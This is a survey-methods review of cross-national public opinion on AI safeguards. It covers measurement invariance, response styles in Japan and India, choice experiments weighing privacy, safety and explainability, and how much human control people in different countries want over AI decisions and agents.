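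At least two studies of attitudes to AI have tested invariance across countries, and they reached opposite results. Talik and colleagues examined a four-statement scale of general attitudes to AI, using answers from 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. The scale had the same structure in all three countries, but the loadings were equal only after the researchers made an exception for the statement that AI is positive for humanity. The intercepts were not equal. Forcing them to be equal worsened one standard measure of fit by 0.025, more than the accepted limit of 0.010. The scale therefore can't show whether Poles like AI more than Americans do. The British and American answers came from an earlier study, so differences in timing and recruitment may have contributed to the failure.

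*Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, by Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, did find support for equal intercepts, using 20,173 responses from 12 countries, including Japan, Brazil and South Africa. Averages can therefore be comparable even across very different societies. But the study's five questions were about people's confidence that they could learn to use AI, which is more concrete than how society should oversee it.

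Neither study measured demand for safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues report that their multi-question scales were reliable, meaning that people answered related questions consistently, but their statistical appendix contains no test of invariance. Comparisons of their national averages therefore depend on the untested assumption that the intercepts are equal, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude would get the same average score in every country.

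### Anchoring vignettes

One remedy is to find out how each person uses the scale. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues set out a way to do this with anchoring vignettes, short fictional cases that respondents rate on the same scale as their own situation. In their surveys, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. When the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the fictional cases, the order reversed.

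The method would suit questions about whether safeguards on AI are adequate. A pollster could describe three banks that use AI to decide on loans. Bank A gives no reasons and hears no appeals. Bank B gives reasons but lets the same software handle complaints. Bank C gives reasons and has a person review each complaint within two weeks. Respondents would rate the safeguards at each bank from 1 to 7, then rate those in their own country. Suppose an Indian rates the banks 4, 6 and 7 and rates India 6, while a Finn rates the banks 1, 3 and 6 and rates Finland 3. Their countries' raw scores are three points apart, but both people consider their country's safeguards about as good as Bank B's.

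Vignettes work only if people judge the fictional banks by the same standards as their country and all understand the descriptions in the same way. They don't correct for fear of criticising the government, because a respondent who is afraid to do so may still be frank about a fictional bank. They also make the questionnaire longer. Choice experiments avoid rating scales, but bad translation and unrepresentative samples can still distort their results.

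### Japan's low scores

Japan had the lowest support for disclosure, at 68 per cent, and the lowest score on the Melbourne assurance measures, at 69. These results may not mean that the Japanese want safeguards less than other people do, because they also score low on questions that should produce opposite answers. Ipsos reports low levels of both excitement and nervousness in Japan. In the Melbourne survey, Japan tied with China for the lowest average on the risks of AI, and only three countries had a lower average on its benefits.

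Japanese respondents also often choose middle answers. Twenty-seven per cent were neutral on whether existing safeguards are adequate, compared with 19 per cent across all 47 countries. In the Pew survey, 55 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, compared with a median of 42 per cent. This fits a 1995 study by Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson, which found that Japanese students used the midpoint of rating scales more than American and Canadian students did.

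A response style would explain all of these results, but so would lukewarm feelings about AI. Japanese support for regulation was close to the 70 per cent average, and AlgoSoc found the Japanese about as keen on a right to complain as people in its other five countries, which is some evidence against a general reluctance to agree. The most likely explanation is a mixture of real indifference to AI and a preference for the middle of the scale. In any case, Japan's 68 per cent is poor evidence that its people care less about disclosure. Pollsters could learn more by checking whether the same respondents also avoid agreeing with statements unrelated to technology.

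### Finland and India

In Finland, 86 per cent of respondents said AI needs regulation and 23 per cent considered existing safeguards adequate. In India the figures were 48 and 73 per cent. At first sight, a tendency to agree with survey statements cannot explain this reversal, because it would raise both Indian figures. If one in five Indian respondents agreed with everything, the figures for the rest would be 35 and 66 per cent, and the gap with Finland on the need for regulation would grow from 38 to 51 percentage points.

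That argument depends on how the statement was worded, which is in some doubt. The Melbourne report prints it as "Regulation of AI is needed", with 71 per cent agreeing in the 17 countries surveyed twice, but also gives an average score of 2.6 for 2024. If a higher score meant more agreement on a seven-point scale, 71 per cent agreement would put the average at 3.8 or above. Either the researchers numbered the answers in reverse, which would be harmless, or respondents saw a statement that regulation is *not* needed and the researchers counted disagreement as support. In the second case, a habit of agreeing would lower India's figure for "needed" and raise its figure for "adequate", which is the pattern in the data. That habit could also help explain why India scored so high on the assurance measures, and a Japanese reluctance to agree would have raised Japan's measured support for regulation.

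Even then, the habit would have to be very common. If Indians and Finns held the same opinions but some Indians agreed with every statement, those people would have to make up 44 per cent of the Indian sample to bring support for regulation down from 86 to 48 per cent. A share that large is unlikely, because the team removed respondents who both failed an attention check and kept choosing the same answer. It would also raise the Indian figure for "adequate" only to 57 per cent, 16 points below the actual result.

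The Pew survey gives separate evidence that Indians are satisfied with how their country handles AI. In it, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in any of the countries. Poushter and colleagues asked people how much they trusted their country, from "a lot" to none, rather than whether they agreed with a statement, and their sample was much broader. Since most of these Indians had heard little or nothing about AI, they were probably expressing general confidence in their government, perhaps with some politeness towards the interviewer. Indians are therefore probably more satisfied with the rules than Finns are, though by less than 50 points. The difference in whether people want regulation at all is much less certain.

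### Differences within countries

As with work-related values, opinions on regulating AI vary much more within countries than between them.

The published Melbourne figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in answers lies between countries. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who agree. For the need for regulation, *p* is 0.70, so the total variance is 0.21. The 47 national percentages have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, or 0.071, which gives a variance between countries of 0.005, about 2.4 per cent of the total. For whether existing safeguards are adequate, the figure is about 7 per cent. These percentages are low partly because a yes-or-no answer does not record how strongly people feel. If the underlying opinions follow a bell curve, they rise to roughly 4 and 10 per cent, still well below the 20 per cent or so for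 work-related values.

Survey answers can differ more between age groups in one country than between countries. In the Pew survey, the share who had heard a lot about AI ranged from 12 per cent in Kenya to 53 per cent in Japan, a gap of 41 points. Within Greece, the gap between adults under 35 and those aged 50 and over was 48 points.

National averages still matter politically, because a government with 86 per cent of the public behind regulation is in a very different position from one whose public is evenly split. But based on the published figures, a randomly chosen person from the Finnish sample and one from the Indian sample would give the same answer 49 per cent of the time, even though these two samples are the furthest apart on the need for regulation.

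## Which safeguards do people choose when they must give something up?

When people have to choose between safeguards, transparency is about as popular in China as in the United States, Germany and Australia, but privacy matters much less to people in China than to people in Australia. Countries also differ considerably in how far they put safety ahead of innovation, and some give opposite answers on who should regulate AI. Forced choices reveal disagreements about priorities that opinion surveys miss, but countries don't differ on everything, and people's preferences are often slight.

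### How a choice experiment works

In a choice experiment, researchers describe two or more options, vary their features at random, and ask people to pick one, rather than asking how important each feature is. If Bank A explains its loan decisions, Bank B hears appeals, and the two are otherwise identical, a borrower who wants both has to show which matters more to her. Because the features vary at random, if people choose options with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the cause. A tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks can't distort the result either, because picking one option means rejecting the others.

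Researchers often analyse these choices with a logit model. It gives each option a value, *V*, which is the sum of the weights of its features:

*V* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the option has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the weight of the feature. The probability that someone picks option A over option B is then:

*P*(A) = exp(*V*(A)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))]

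If two options have the same value, the probability that a person chooses option A is 50 per cent. Adding a feature with a weight of 0.2 to option A raises that probability to 55 per cent, and adding a feature with a weight of 1 instead raises it to 73 per cent.

These weights are hard to compare across countries because the model can't separate how much people care about a feature from how consistently they choose. If many people in one country pick at random, all of that country's weights shrink together, and its public looks indifferent to every feature. Ratios between weights within a country don't have this problem, so it is safer to compare how countries rank the features than to compare the sizes of their weights.

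### Eleven principles in four countries

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran an experiment of this kind with 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They tested 11 principles that recur in published guidelines on AI ethics. Each participant imagined one setting (medical care, a bank loan application or education) and chose between two AI systems 11 times. Each system offered four of the principles, and each principle consisted of a few short promises.

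The 11 principles don't correspond exactly to the usual safeguards. Transparency covered both decisions "explained in simple terms" and public source code. Justice and fairness included the chance to appeal as well as the prevention of bias. Human control was not one of the principles.

Across the four countries, privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Trustworthiness (0.150) and the avoidance of harm (0.144) were so close behind transparency that their order could be due to chance. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The table gives each country's results as the probability that someone picks a system with the principle over an otherwise equal one without it.

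| Principle | China | United States | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 52% | 57% | 56% | 59% |
| Justice and fairness | 54% | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Transparency | 53% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| Avoidance of harm | 51% | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| Trustworthiness | 52% | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| Responsibility | 52% | 53% | 54% | 55% |

For transparency, the weight was 0.126 in China and 0.216 in Australia, which raises a 50 per cent chance to about 53 and 55 per cent respectively. No country differed significantly from the average on this principle. But the samples are small, and the margin of error for China runs from about 51 to 55 per cent, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Privacy had a weight of only 0.076 in China, compared with 0.372 in Australia, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Chinese participants also gave significantly less weight than average to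 avoiding harm and, by smaller margins, to fairness, trustworthiness, responsibility and freedom.

The published Chinese weights seem to contain an error. For Germany and Australia, each weight is the four-country average plus that country's deviation from it, but each Chinese weight is the German weight plus the Chinese deviation. Correcting this would lower the Chinese figure for fairness from 54 to 52 per cent and the figure for harm from 51 to 50, and the rest of the column would not change. Fairness and transparency would still be the top two principles in China.

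The Chinese weights are low on most principles, so some of the difference may come from Chinese respondents choosing less consistently. Carroll and colleagues found that the countries differed significantly in preferences, consistency or both, but their test can't separate the two. The rankings suggest that preferences do differ. Privacy counted for about twice as much as fairness in Australia but less than fairness in China, and random answers alone would not reverse the order.

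Translation may explain part of the result on harm. The German heading for this principle, *kein Schaden*, means "no harm", while the Chinese one, *wú èyì*, means "without malice". The promises under the headings were accurate in both languages, but participants in China who went mainly by the heading would have been choosing a system with good intentions rather than a safe one.

Recruitment is another possible explanation. The researchers recruited participants in China through the online platform Credamo and those in the other three countries through Prolific, so any difference between the platforms would look like a difference between countries. The Chinese sample was also young, with two-thirds under 35, compared with 30 per cent of the American sample. But age is unlikely to be the main reason, because the German sample was nearly as young and its answers were close to the average.

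### The people who seem not to care

Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants, regardless of country, into four groups by their pattern of choices. About 13 per cent cared mostly about privacy, 8 per cent cared mostly about avoiding harm, and 32 per cent gave some weight to nearly everything. The largest group, at 47 per cent, had hardly any preferences beyond a slight one for responsibility, which meant that developers would accept legal liability and a policy would support whistle-blowers. The model places about 64 per cent of Chinese participants and 35 per cent of Australians in this group.

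The researchers call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they may trust institutions to look after such matters. That is possible, but the design allows another explanation. Every system came with exactly four principles, so having one always meant going without another. Someone who wanted all 11 equally would therefore choose the same way as someone who wanted none, or someone who clicked at random to finish sooner. This means the 47 per cent figure is not evidence that nearly half of users would be content without safeguards. For the same reason, the percentages in the table compare each principle with a weak alternative, roughly solidarity, and not with having no safeguard at all.

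Neither participants' general attitudes to AI nor how much they thought they knew about it predicted which group they fell into. This agrees with the survey evidence that liking AI and wanting checks on it are separate.

The setting mattered about as much as the country for some principles. Fairness ranked first for the bank loan but mattered much less in education, and that gap was larger than the gap between any two countries. Avoiding harm mattered most in medicine.

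All these effects are small compared with what the model leaves unexplained. On average, the basic model assigned a probability of about 51 per cent to the system a participant picked, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Adding country and setting raised this to 52 per cent, and sorting people into the four groups raised it to 53. The principles influence choices, but too weakly to predict what a particular person will choose.

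### Safety or innovation, and who decides

Lundgren and Tallberg used a much larger sample to study how people choose between ways of regulating AI. In December 2025 they surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

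People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Putting governments in charge and regulating internationally each added only 2.9 points. The most popular combination was international regulation by governments to promote safety, which people would choose about 59 per cent of the time. They would choose national self-regulation by firms to promote innovation 41 per cent of the time.

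The averages hide large differences between countries. The table shows each effect in percentage points, next to the same people's average agreement that AI "requires regulation", where 7 means strong agreement. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
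|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

These effects understate how often people choose safety when the two proposals have different purposes, because both had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that Britons chose safety about 69 per cent of the time, Americans 65 per cent, Indians 53 per cent and Chinese respondents 51 per cent.

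In China, who regulates affected respondents' choices about eight times as much as the regulation's purpose. On these estimates, Chinese respondents would choose national, government-led regulation that promotes innovation 57 per cent of the time, and safety rules that firms develop internationally 43 per cent of the time. Brazilian respondents slightly preferred regulation by firms to regulation by governments.

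People's choices varied less by what the AI was used for than by country. Safety added 12.1 points for AI in the workplace, 11.8 in policing and 13.7 in warfare. For workplace AI, people had no clear preference between governments and firms, but they favoured governments by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing.

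Many respondents don't seem to have thought hard about their choices. About 39 per cent of them, and 53 per cent of those in India, failed a check that they were reading the questions, though the check was demanding. People also chose the first-listed proposal 56 per cent of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal nearly as much as aiming at safety did. Neither problem biases the comparison between features, because order on the page was unrelated to content, but careless answers make every effect look smaller than it is. When Lundgren and Tallberg kept only the people who passed the check, the preferences became slightly stronger and the pattern stayed the same.

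The results for India are the least certain. Few Indians with little schooling took part, and the researchers corrected for this by counting some of them up to 17 times as much as the average respondent. Without that correction, the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in both India and China.

Differences in how prosperous the samples were explain only a little of the difference between countries. Preference for safety was 8.5 points lower among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. In the Indian sample, 48 per cent had high incomes for their country, compared with 13.5 per cent in the British one. Even if all the extra high earners in the Indian sample also had high education and professional or managerial jobs, they would account for about 3 points of the 19-point gap between India and the UK.

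A more serious problem is that the choice between safety and AI innovation also measures enthusiasm for AI, since people who are keen on AI had a reason to choose innovation. People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly, and Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Their near-even split may therefore reflect high acceptance of AI more than low concern about its dangers.

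### Accuracy against explanation

Neither experiment asked people to accept a worse decision in return for a safeguard, which is a more realistic sacrifice because some of the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries to make this choice between February and November 2023. The options were an AI system with "a high degree of accuracy" that reached its decisions in a comprehensible way, and a more accurate one whose decisions nobody could follow.

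Of the 12,563 who answered, 70 per cent chose the comprehensible system. A majority chose it on every continent: 63 per cent in Asia, 68 in Europe, 72 in Africa, 73 in Australia and about 80 in both North and South America. The differences are hard to interpret because the hospitals surveyed whoever was willing, and the patients differed between continents. The median age was 32 in Africa and 55 in Europe, and 15 per cent of European patients skipped the question, compared with 4 per cent in Asia. Continental averages also hide differences between countries.

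The question did not specify how much accuracy the patients would lose. Since both systems sounded accurate, many may have thought they were giving up almost nothing. When British researchers put a similar choice to citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss it, 86 to 92 per cent of jurors instead preferred the more accurate system in health care, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review. The jurors favoured explanation in other fields, however, such as criminal justice. The review also describes a choice experiment on skin diseases in which explanation carried 27 per cent of the weight in patients' decisions and accuracy 21 per cent.

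The weight people give to each feature of a system depends on the range of options that researchers offer. In a Danish experiment on health care, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the doctor's responsibility for decisions carried 47 per cent of the weight, explanation 27 per cent, and the AI system's performance only 7 per cent. But every system on offer performed at least as well as doctors, so people had little reason to worry about performance. It would presumably have carried more weight if one of the systems had missed a third of tumours.

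*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) gives a clearer answer because it puts figures on the loss. Participants saw predictions about matters such as credit and reoffending, and could choose between an opaque model and a simple rule that was less accurate. About 80 per cent would give up as much as 4 per cent of the model's accuracy for the rule, and about 30 per cent still preferred the rule at a loss of 25 per cent. These participants, who all answered the same survey, differed from one another much more than the continents in Busch and colleagues' study did.

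In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) compared several safeguards with accuracy at once. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between systems for screening applications. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied the safeguards independently of that rate.

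| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

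An explanation therefore influenced choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as exact exchange rates, because the effects are averages across people who want very different things.

Applicants placed about the same value on an appeal whether the system's error rate was 10 per cent or 30 per cent, and the same was true of an explanation and an audit. If they had valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. People may want a hearing for its own sake, as a matter of respect. They may also doubt that an appeal to a careless employer would do much good, which would lower its value as the need for it rose.

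No one yet knows whether Indians or Nigerians would make the same trades as these Americans. Comparing existing experiments from different countries would not settle it. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* reviews 28 choice experiments on AI in medicine, with seven of the 27 studies from China and six from Australia, but they cover uses from cancer screening to general health services. The Danish result shows how much the weight people give accuracy depends on the options they are offered. To compare countries, researchers would have to offer the same error rates and safeguards in each one.

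Studies should also make people give something up for a safeguard. Applicants in Wang and colleagues' study gave up nothing to appeal, but real appeals take time and may fail. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* presents an experiment in a random sample of the German population that varied an AI system's cost, autonomy, reliability and transparency. Repeating it in several countries, with waiting times added, would come closer to the choice that a bank or a hospital faces.

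### Do forced choices enlarge the differences between countries?

Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same people an ordinary opinion question and had them make forced choices, so the two kinds of answers can be compared directly. On whether AI requires regulation, the highest- and lowest-scoring countries, China and India, are 0.8 points apart on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. If the preferences behind the forced choices follow a bell curve, the British and the Chinese are also about half a standard deviation apart on safety versus innovation. Careless answers probably shrink the second gap more than the first, so the true difference in priorities may be somewhat larger.

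The order of the countries changes more than the distance between them, mostly because China falls from first on the need for regulation to last on putting safety first. Britain stays near the top and India near the bottom. Response style explains part of China's reversal, since Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. But the two results are also compatible, because someone can want a lot of regulation and want it to help the country's AI industry.

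Forcing people to choose reveals disagreement about who should regulate AI that agree-or-disagree questions miss. Majorities in the Melbourne survey approved of government regulation, self-regulation and international law. When made to choose, Chinese respondents favour governments and national rules, while Brazilians lean towards firms and international rules. The two countries rank these options differently, but most people in both may well want all of them.

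The Ipsos survey and Carroll and colleagues' experiment both found little difference between Chinese and American views on transparency. Support for disclosure was nearly equal in the survey, and transparency had almost the same effect on choices in both countries in the experiment. The measures differ, however, because the survey covered disclosure and the experiment mainly covered explanation and public code.

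Forced choices can also make preferences look stronger than they are, because someone who barely prefers safety counts the same as someone who insists on it. When Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents rated each proposal separately, giving a proposal the aim of safety raised its average rating out of 7 by only 0.2 points. The least popular combination, national self-regulation by firms to promote innovation, still scored about 4.5, above the midpoint of the scale.

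## Do people in different societies want the same degree of human control?

In the countries studied so far, most people want a human to keep some control over important AI decisions, but they differ over how much. The main comparison between cultures found that Chinese respondents cared somewhat less than European Americans about controlling AI, and much more about feeling connected to it. Because that finding concerns AI that people might live or work with, it is poor evidence about whether they want banks and officials to leave decisions to machines. There is hardly any comparable data on that question.

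### Four levels of control

A bank could decide on a loan in four main ways: an employee decides alone, an employee decides after seeing a model's advice, the model decides but an employee can intervene, or the model decides alone. The 84 per cent of people in the Melbourne survey who valued human intervention could have had either the second or the third in mind, and the EU's rules on human oversight don't specify which of the two is required. The difference matters to the applicant because an employee who makes the decision has to form a view of the applicant's case, while one who can only intervene might never look at it.

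Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked Swiss adults to choose the best arrangement for each of seven decisions. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the population on age, gender, language, education and political orientation. The table averages the answers over the seven decisions, leaving out the 1 to 2 per cent who didn't know.

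| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The second option requires a human to check every decision, so anyone who would have been content with spot checks had no suitable answer.

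Support for keeping AI out rose by 7.5 percentage points, and a fall in support for AI decisions with a human check accounted for more than half of that rise. The overall shift was modest. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), the average answer rose from 2.72 to 2.86, and two-thirds of people still wanted humans and AI to share the work. The average rose more for loans, from 2.55 to 2.81.

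The type of decision mattered much more than the date. In 2023 about 40 per cent wanted a human alone to make decisions such as releasing a prisoner or stopping a patient's therapy, and only about 3 per cent would have let AI stop a therapy without human oversight. People were much more comfortable with AI that detects fake news or sets insurance premiums.

Baumann and colleagues link the change to the spread of generative AI. Swiss news coverage of AI had increased sharply, and by the second survey 96 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT. But two surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in those 17 months, and Swiss opinion may well have changed again since 2023.

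Switzerland's language regions allow something close to a comparison of cultures under the same federal law, although the cantons organise their own hospitals. In 2022, 30 per cent of French speakers and 28 per cent of German speakers wanted a human alone to decide whether to stop a therapy. By 2023 the figures were 56 and 32 per cent. Deep-seated values can hardly have changed that much in 17 months, so something faster must have opened the gap. The researchers suggest that the media presented AI differently in the two regions. Culture could still have affected how people reacted to the news, but a survey conducted only in 2023 might easily have made a recent divergence look like an old one.

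A study of one country can't show whether the Swiss want more human control than other people do, but it does show that comparisons between countries need to cover the same decisions at about the same time. The German and Belgian experiments that Biały and colleagues review had results similar to the Swiss ones. In the German experiment, from 2020, people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and they consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. The three countries are close together, so their agreement is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

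### Control and connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese people, European Americans and African Americans. It drew on a theory from cultural psychology that co-author Hazel Rose Markus helped develop. In this theory, people with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate individuals who act on the world according to their own goals. People with an interdependent model see themselves as bound up with other people and their surroundings, and expect to adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans and the interdependent model more common among Chinese people, with African Americans drawing on both.

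The researchers extended this to AI by treating it as part of a person's surroundings. They predicted that people who expect to act on their surroundings would want AI to be a tool that waits for instructions. People who expect their surroundings to act on them too would be more comfortable with AI that takes the initiative, and would care more about their relationship with it.

To check the premise, the team showed 373 people seven pictures of a person and their environment, with arrows showing how strongly each influences the other. Participants chose the picture they considered ideal, on a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese respondents.

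The main study had 348 participants: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. Each read about one imaginary AI system, which managed a home, people's well-being, teamwork, learning, wildlife conservation or a factory. They rated how important it was "for people to have control over" what the AI does and to have a sense of connection with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as AI with "little autonomy" or AI with "autonomy". These choices measured how much they wanted AI to be an active influence.

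| Measure | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation between groups (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for AI as an active influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column gives the share of all the variation in answers that comes from differences between the three groups, and this share is smallest for control. The Chinese average for control is about half a standard deviation below the European American average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would value control more than a randomly chosen European American about 35 per cent of the time. The Chinese average is still well above the midpoint of the scale, so both groups want control. European Americans rate it far above connection, while Chinese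 participants rate the two about equally.

African Americans valued control over AI about as much as European Americans did, but valued connection with it significantly more. So people can want a closer relationship with AI without wanting less control over it.

Participants from different societies differed most when they had to choose between paired descriptions of AI. For example, 76 per cent of Chinese participants preferred AI with autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. But forced choices can make slight preferences look strong, and participants were not told what the AI would be free to do.

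The Chinese participants were younger than the European Americans, and more of them were men (70 per cent, compared with 46 per cent), but adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI reduced the gap on control only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44 points. A habit of giving high ratings can't explain the results, because the Chinese participants gave lower ratings for control and higher ratings for connection. An effect of translation is harder to rule out, because each of those two measures depends on a single question.

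The link to the theory is also indirect. The people who chose between the pictures did not rate AI, so there is no evidence that individuals with a more interdependent view of themselves care less about controlling AI. The group averages fit the theory, but Chinese enthusiasm for AI could also explain them. Ge and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

### Support and complications

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but some later work supports parts of the result. In a choice experiment by Carroll and colleagues, participants in China gave less weight than average to freedom and autonomy, a principle the researchers associate with consent and with letting users adjust AI decisions. On connection, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports a study by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine in which East Asians expected to enjoy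 talking to chatbots more than Westerners did. Greater exposure to chatbots did not fully account for the difference. But the participants were responding to hypothetical conversations and may have felt differently about real ones.

Japan fits the theory less well. Psychologists usually describe it as an interdependent society, so Japanese people should want connection with AI, as Chinese people do. But in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants in Japan and South Korea, like those in the United States and Germany, saw AI as less humanlike than participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil did. Making the AI more humanlike also led participants in Japan to trust it less and be less inclined to use it again. Seeing AI as humanlike isn't the same as wanting a connection with it. Although the desire for humanlike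 AI increased with a country's cultural distance from the United States, the results don't divide neatly into East and West.

Sui, Shen and Zhou offer a different cultural explanation in *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*. They analysed more than 12,000 product reviews and ran four experiments, and found that people in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them, were less keen on humanlike AI services. They attribute this to anxiety about social interaction. A 2011 comparison of 33 nations by Michele Gelfand and her colleagues rated China, Japan and South Korea as tighter than the United States. Tightness could therefore help account for the Japanese reaction, but it makes the Chinese wish for connection harder to explain.

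### AI agents

AI agents make the question of control more practical because they carry out tasks of several steps on a person's behalf, such as comparing flights, booking one and paying for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 uses of agents in nine areas of life. How much participants wanted to automate varied greatly between areas. When answering in their own words, they often favoured letting the agent do most of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final say.

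This shows a weakness in the four-level scale, which doesn't distinguish who does the work from who has the authority. Someone might let an agent find the flight, fill in the forms and choose the seat, but insist on pressing "buy". That person has delegated nearly all the work but kept control of the decision that matters.

Consumers in Greater China seem to want a similar arrangement. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a survey of 1,050 people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, in which 77 per cent wanted a human to approve an AI agent's actions beforehand and only one in ten were comfortable with letting agents act fully independently. Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks and has an interest in showing that people are wary. Even so, its summary, *Building Trust as AI Agents Take Hold* (2026), describes mainland consumers as among the most willing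 to let agents act for them.

The 77 per cent who want approval and the 76 per cent of Ge and colleagues' Chinese participants who preferred AI with autonomy are compatible findings, because a person can want an assistant that shows initiative but asks before it pays. The surveys also differed: Ge and colleagues' participants were imagining an ideal future system, not a current product that could spend their money, and Blackbox's figure includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. Without answers to the same question from the United States, we cannot tell whether Chinese consumers want less control over agents than Americans do.

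In an international survey by the consultancy EY (2026), people were most open to AI acting for them without human intervention on familiar, low-risk tasks, such as applying a discount at the checkout. Sixteen per cent of respondents had used AI that acted for them in this way in the previous six months.

### Steering an assistant and keeping officials in charge

Personal control is control over one's own assistant. The user gives the instructions, bears most of the consequences and can switch to another product. Under institutional control, an official or a bank employee can overrule a model, and the person affected has no such power. A borrower may want her own assistant to act freely but still want an employee to decide on her loan. Another borrower may insist on approving everything his assistant does, yet prefer the bank's model to its staff because he thinks the staff are prejudiced.

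None of the six systems in Ge and colleagues' study decides whether someone gets a loan, a benefit or parole, and their theory doesn't clearly predict what people would want in those cases. If people with an interdependent view of the self worry less about control, they might be happier to let a machine decide. But if they care more about relationships, they might object more strongly to losing the official they used to deal with.

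People's attitudes to different uses of AI may be related. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed the answers that 30,994 people in 35 countries gave to an online survey in summer 2023. On average across the countries, 76 per cent would use an AI companion for day-to-day tasks, 61 per cent would discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50 per cent would let an AI teach their child and 45 per cent would let one diagnose them. Country figures ranged from 51 to 89 per cent for the companion and from 26 to 71 per cent for diagnosis. The highest and lowest countries were still nearly 30 points apart after the researchers adjusted for gender, trust in online information and several measures of well-being.

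In the study's statistical model, willingness to accept an AI companion and an AI doctor have a correlation of about 0.6. Each therefore accounts for little more than a third of the variation in the other, even though people choose both services for themselves. Either could easily be more weakly related to willingness to accept AI in decisions that an authority makes about them. The questions also measure acceptance rather than demand for human control, and someone who would let an AI diagnose them might still want a human doctor to confirm the result.

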